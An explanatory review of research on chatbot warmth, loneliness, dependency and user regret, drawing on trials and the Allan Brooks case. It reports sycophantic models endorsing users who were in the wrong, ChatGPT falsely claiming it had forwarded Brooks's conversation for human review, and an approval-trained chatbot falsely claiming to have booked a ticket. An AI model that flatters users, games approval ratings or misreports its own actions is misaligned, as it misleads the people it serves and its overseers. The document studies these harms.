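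#### What happened to liking

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging it was. In the first session, the warm versions (λ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Ratings of the warm versions of the chatbot fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points over the same period. People tiring of the warm chatbot therefore explains less than half of the change in the gap between the two. People found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

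If the lead shrank at a steady rate, it would still have been about 9.6 points in the fifth session, so a seven-day A/B test like Meta's could favour the warm version without showing that much of its advantage was temporary. A longer test might also have favoured the warm versions, since they were still ahead after a month.

People found the chatbot most appealing at a warmth level of 0.5 and reacted against it at 1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.28.

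#### What happened to wanting

Kirk and colleagues used *separation distress* as their main measure of wanting. At the end of each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions. They rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for warmer ones.

Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The statement may have meant more to them then simply because the loss was near. Feeling sad that something is ending is also not quite the same as feeling an urge to return to it.

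Another result is better evidence of wanting. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot, especially with the warm versions.

The researchers also classified participants by how their own liking and wanting changed over the month.

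| | Wanting grew | Wanting did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Liking grew | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency, but most of these people would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. The researchers estimate that warmth produced one additional case for every 23 people, a difference of about four percentage points. They estimate one additional case for every 11 people who had both a warm chatbot and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither.

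#### Whether it did people any good

The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the weeks. By the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others).

People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group seemed to have improved, while the personal group had stayed the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials. The personal conversations may have harmed nobody but taken up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial.

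Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement is a better way to think about such chatbots, with heavy use crowding out healthier activities. Their trial couldn't test this because they set the length of each session and paid people £12 an hour, so participants couldn't stay longer than they had intended. About 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but this is hard to compare with how people feel about an evening of unpaid chatbot use.

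The chatbot was also not tuned on engagement. The researchers increased its warmth directly, whether or not this made people talk for longer. The trial shows what effects warmth, a trait that engagement tuning might encourage, can have in a general model made to act more like a companion. Using general models for companionship is common, since far more of the participants had previously turned to general assistants for company or emotional support than to dedicated companion apps.

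### Two weeks without an assistant

To find out what people do instead of using chatbots, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses on other devices.

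Productivity was the most frequent reason 84.4% of these people used ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, which would be enough to move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10).

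The result for time spent socialising is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Socialising time rose by 0.13 standard deviations more in the two-week group, but a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if giving up AI had no effect. The gap between the groups also widened over the two weeks, which is better evidence of an effect because it is unlikely to have been chance.

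Participants worked about as long without ChatGPT as they had with it. This is a little surprising, since losing a time-saving tool might be expected to lengthen their hours. They may have got less done, which the study didn't measure, or ChatGPT may have been improving their work more than it reduced their hours.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to help them may have reported that it did. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, but giving up AI for a day is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up for two weeks. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey compared with 86% of the others. Those who kept to the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71. The researchers found similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. The findings also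 don't cover people who would have refused to give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most dependent on it.

Two weeks after the study ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and said they were using AI less. But the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no reliable difference between the groups. If the break had shown the two-week group that their old use was a waste of time, one would expect a lasting cut in those records. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the phones' own records did show a lasting cut in use.

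The trial doesn't show whether engagement tuning had anything to do with the loneliness. OpenAI uses some engagement signals in tuning ChatGPT, but participants gave up every blocked assistant, regardless of how it was trained. An assistant trained only to give correct answers could replace just as much time with other people, since people have less reason to ask a friend when the assistant is nearly always right.

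### Losing something without regretting it

In answer to an open question, some of Zhao and colleagues' participants said they had begun asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with coworkers. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a lentil soup recipe and has a good one in two minutes. If she had phoned her father instead, they would have talked for half an hour, mostly about other things. She has lost that conversation, but she doesn't regret the two minutes, because she got what she wanted and saved time.

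A woman might use a chatbot without thinking of phoning her father instead, whereas a man who scrolls past midnight can hardly avoid thinking of sleep. To regret the lost calls, she would have to notice that she now phones her father less often and connect this with dozens of short, sensible requests to the chatbot. If she did, she might regret the habit, though probably not any particular session.

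Some participants mentioned lost time. About 9% of the answers from the two-week group credited better social lives to having more free time or fewer distractions, and about 8% described turning to people for help they would otherwise have asked AI for. These percentages only reflect what people wrote, so they don't show which explanation matters more. In about 42% of the answers, people reported little or no change in their social lives.

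The benefit of stopping didn't depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, which suggests that lost hours were not the main cause of loneliness. But the researchers relied on participants' own estimates of their daily use, and people are often poor judges of how long they spend on an app. The benefit was greater among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

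There is reasonable evidence that using general assistants displaces some contact with other people, as research on giving up social media has also found. It is less clear that people valued that contact more than the assistant's help. Some may have preferred to get a recipe without phoning anyone. Participants became slightly more satisfied with their social interactions, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither their emotional state nor their broader wellbeing changed measurably.

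### Giving people a chatbot to use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, but not regret.

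None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes, including the engaging voice, which was the closest the trial came to a feature designed to hold people's attention. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using it at all made people lonelier. It also can't isolate the effect of engagement tuning, because no group had a version without whatever tuning OpenAI had done.

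People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, according to the abstract quoted by Fortune (2025). The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, so anyone who stayed longer did so by choice. This makes the trial more informative about voluntary use than Kirk and colleagues' fixed sessions. But participants weren't randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot and more free time to do so.

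Fortune (2026) reports that a French experiment compared chatbot conversations with ordinary life among 12,365 adults over 28 days. The experiment found that people thought their conversations with a chatbot went better than they would have with a human, but that the chats may have left them lonelier. This appears to be the trial that Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered in advance as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. They planned to encourage one group to have daily personal conversations with an AI while the other group carried on as usual, and to measure loneliness, wellbeing and contact with other people. The short published description doesn't mention regret or engagement tuning.

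If the French result is right, people can be pleased with each conversation and still be worse off after a month. They would then report very little regret in a survey at the end of each chat. To detect the harm, researchers would have to follow them for weeks and compare them with people who weren't using the chatbot.

### People who already have a companion

Most participants in these trials had not sought out a companion app. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 active users of one such app, Character.AI, for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). About half had used it for a long time. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 under a different title.

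Some 237 of the users also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. That is about 100 messages a session, whereas the Australian conversations with general assistants about tutoring or health averaged about three turns. Even if half the messages came from the characters, these sessions were much longer, and long sessions have more room to displace something. (The people who shared their histories may not be typical, and the researchers adjusted for this in their analysis.)

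People who used character chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, according to a newsletter summary, *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*. This is only a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek company in an app. The researchers measured wellbeing and how intensively people used the chatbots, but not whether users thought their time was well spent. They also asked whether people would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available. This is roughly the reverse of the Harris Poll's question about wishing TikTok had never been invented, and neither question is a good measure of regret over time spent.

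The study also can't show what engagement tuning does, because Character.AI has not disclosed how it trains its models. Dora Zhao, one of the researchers, told PhillyVoice that AI companions "are designed to promote engagement". That is plausible, but it could mean that the company trained its models on users' behaviour or only that it designed an app people like to use.

Two studies have followed users of companion chatbots for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again and found that those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, and that this was linked to spending less time with people in person. They seem to have asked about in-person time only in the second survey. If so, the study can't show whether that time had fallen since the first survey or had been low all along.

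The other study, published in *Psychological Science*, covered adults in four English-speaking countries. It found that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If both are true, comparing users with non-users at a single moment would overstate the harm from chatbots, because some of the users' loneliness came before they used chatbots.

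Some companion users may have little social contact for a chatbot to displace. Dolan mentions a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported feeling lonely and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. But a student who would otherwise have talked to someone down the corridor has lost a chance to make a friend, and she may never regret it because she can't know how the evening would have gone.

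## Regret over what a chatbot led someone to believe or do

The fifth condition for feed-like regret is that users recognise what they have lost. A woman whose chatbot has wrongly assured her that her sister is jealous of her will find that hard while she believes it, because nothing seems wrong. If she acts on the belief and later learns the truth, she may regret what she did. A survey about wasted time would miss this regret over consequences.

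### What people did on Claude's advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
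- her value judgments don't reflect her own values;
- her actions go against her values.

They chose these three because each can lead people to do things they later regret. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, so the term doesn't cover a driver who can no longer read a map because she relies on a satnav.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A smaller model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Suppose a user fears that some common symptoms mean they have a rare disease. The potential is "none" if Claude explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the disease without caveats. Anthropic gives the following rates for severe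 potential.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Even the most common kind therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 a day. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

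The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about one in 5,600. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude had written or helped to write, often to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many regretted it at once, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (To protect privacy, a language model summarised the conversations and gave illustrative quotations, so these may not be anyone's exact words.)

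In another group of about 50, people had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them still expressed belief rather than regret.

The study's method is part of the reason that people seem to regret bad messages but not false beliefs. Its software treated expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone against the user's values, but it could detect a false belief from anything the user said or did. A man who sent a cruel message and felt pleased with it would probably not have been counted among those who acted against their values. It is more informative that the people with false beliefs still held them, because people who had realised their mistake could presumably have been counted in that group too.

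### Approval can come before regret

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but remained above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief.

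This fits Anderson and colleagues' point that people rate advice before they know how it turned out, so they may give it a good rating before they feel any regret.

If someone never discovers the mistake, the regret never comes at all. The amount of regret in a survey depends on three things:

reported regret = share of users misled × share of those who find out × share of those who then regret it

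A survey of regret misses people who never find out that a chatbot misled them. In a hypothetical case, two chatbots have 1,000 users each. The first misleads 50 people, and 40 of them find out. The second misleads 200 people but is more convincing, so only 20 find out. If everyone who finds out reports regret, the second chatbot gets half as many reports as the first, although it misled four times as many people.

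Low reported regret is weak evidence that a chatbot does no harm, but a high level is still worth taking seriously, since people seldom regret something for no reason. Researchers could detect harm that users haven't reported regretting by checking users' beliefs against the facts, or by asking the same people again after several months.

The high ratings don't show that people liked being harmed, either, because some of the thumbs-up in the real data may have rewarded useful help. In one of the study's invented conversations, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers present the first reply as disempowering, but many tired people would prefer it and have no reason to regret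 following it.

The study is also limited to one company's users, and other chatbots may behave differently and attract different people. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who regretted a message the next day but never mentioned it in that conversation. The reported rates of actual harm are therefore probably too low. Users chose whether to rate their conversations, so those who did may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

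The classification was also imprecise. In a check of only 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same severity rating as a human about 74% of the time and came within one level about 96% of the time.

Claude is a general assistant, so these rates may not apply to companion chatbots. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was more attached to Claude. If attachment makes people more likely to act on what a chatbot tells them, companion apps could lead to more regret over what users came to believe or do, but this study can't test that.

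### Three weeks before the regret

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, took three weeks to realise that ChatGPT had misled him. His story began on 6 May 2025, about a week after OpenAI had started to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, according to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, he had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 21 days.

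That is more than 14 hours a day, so Brooks lost a lot of time as well. But while he believed the fate of the world depended on him, he was unlikely to think he was wasting his time. A survey in the second week might have found no regret of either kind.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran some of the messages through software that OpenAI had helped develop to study users' emotional wellbeing. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These figures would be more informative alongside the same figures for ordinary conversations,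 in which a chatbot may also agree with nearly everything the user says.

Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody responded to him. He then checked ChatGPT's claims with Gemini, Google's chatbot, and eventually got the answer that they weren't possible. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him calling the experience "the most traumatic thing in my life" and describing his shame and embarrassment. The shame suggests that he felt regret as well as anger at OpenAI, which he is suing.

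Michigan Public also describes a user named James, who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across Brooks's story. He and Brooks would have answered a question about regret very differently at that moment, largely regardless of which of them a chatbot had misled more.

OpenAI's feedback system was badly suited to regret that arrives this late. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team. Its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and a later one encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". By then there were more than a million words to choose from. (OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*,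 that Brooks had used an earlier version, and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.)

### Experiments with flattering advice

We can't tell from one man's story whether flattery affects most people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

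The researchers first checked how often chatbots take the user's side. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One person had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

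In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it, then rated how they felt. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to challenge them. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the replies took the participant's side.

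| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read flattering replies were more sure of themselves and less willing to make peace, yet they rated the advice as better and were more inclined to return for advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Their judgments changed little with the reply's tone, warm or neutral, or with whether they thought a person had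 written it.

The team did not include neutral advice for comparison because it found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the third experiment, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

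Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did or whether they regretted it later. If flattery causes regret, some of it will be over things people failed to do, such as never making up with a brother. Gilovich and Medvec's work suggests that people dwell on such failures mostly when they look back over many years, so asking participants about regret at the end of the experiment would have been much too early.

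### How this differs from a misleading feed

Feeds also mislead people. Misinformation was among the most common problems in the videos that Mozilla's volunteers regretted watching, and people have no more reason to regret believing a false post than a false reply from a chatbot.

But a post is usually for many readers, and some of them may object to it in the comments. A chatbot's reply is for one person, and often nobody else sees it. It can also be about things no fact-checker could look up. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the beliefs that Claude was most likely to distort were about what other people thought or felt. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband still loves her gets an answer based only on her side of the story, and she can't check it against a reliable source as she could a claim about vaccine safety.

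A friend who has heard only one side may still know the husband, or get tired of the subject. Stanford HAI, describing Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations, notes that the chatbots didn't push back as a human confidant typically would. Brooks got that pushback from another chatbot, so chatbots can provide it. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

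How much pushback people get may depend on which chatbot they use. 404 Media reported that researchers in New York and London had five models talk to a simulated user who showed signs of delusion, and found that some models were riskier than others.

Chatbots also take people closer to acting than feeds do. A feed might persuade a man that his girlfriend is manipulative, but he would still have to decide what to say to her. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude sometimes wrote the whole message and added when to send it. A user who sent such a message might later regret both sending it and not using his own words. Users usually asked for this help, and Claude wasn't pushing them towards it, so they may be more inclined to blame themselves afterwards.

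### Training on approval alone

A company could cause this kind of regret without trying to keep people talking. If it trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees with them, training would make agreement more likely, even when the user is wrong. A user could then leave a two-minute chat satisfied, act on the advice and regret it a week later.

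There is some evidence for each step. Users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering advice after reading a single reply. OpenAI initially attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot trained on approval learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket. A real traveller would have been happy with that answer until the day of the trip. No study has traced the whole sequence in real users, from a chatbot's training to their eventual regret.

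The effect also isn't inevitable. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more replies made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So this reward model didn't reinforce users' apparent preference for such conversations, but it didn't reliably counteract it either. The invented conversations were unlike everyday use, and the software that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

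Choosing chatbot versions by how often users return could have a similar effect to training on thumbs-up ratings, because people who received flattering advice said they were more likely to come back. OpenAI's promise not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent would not prevent this.
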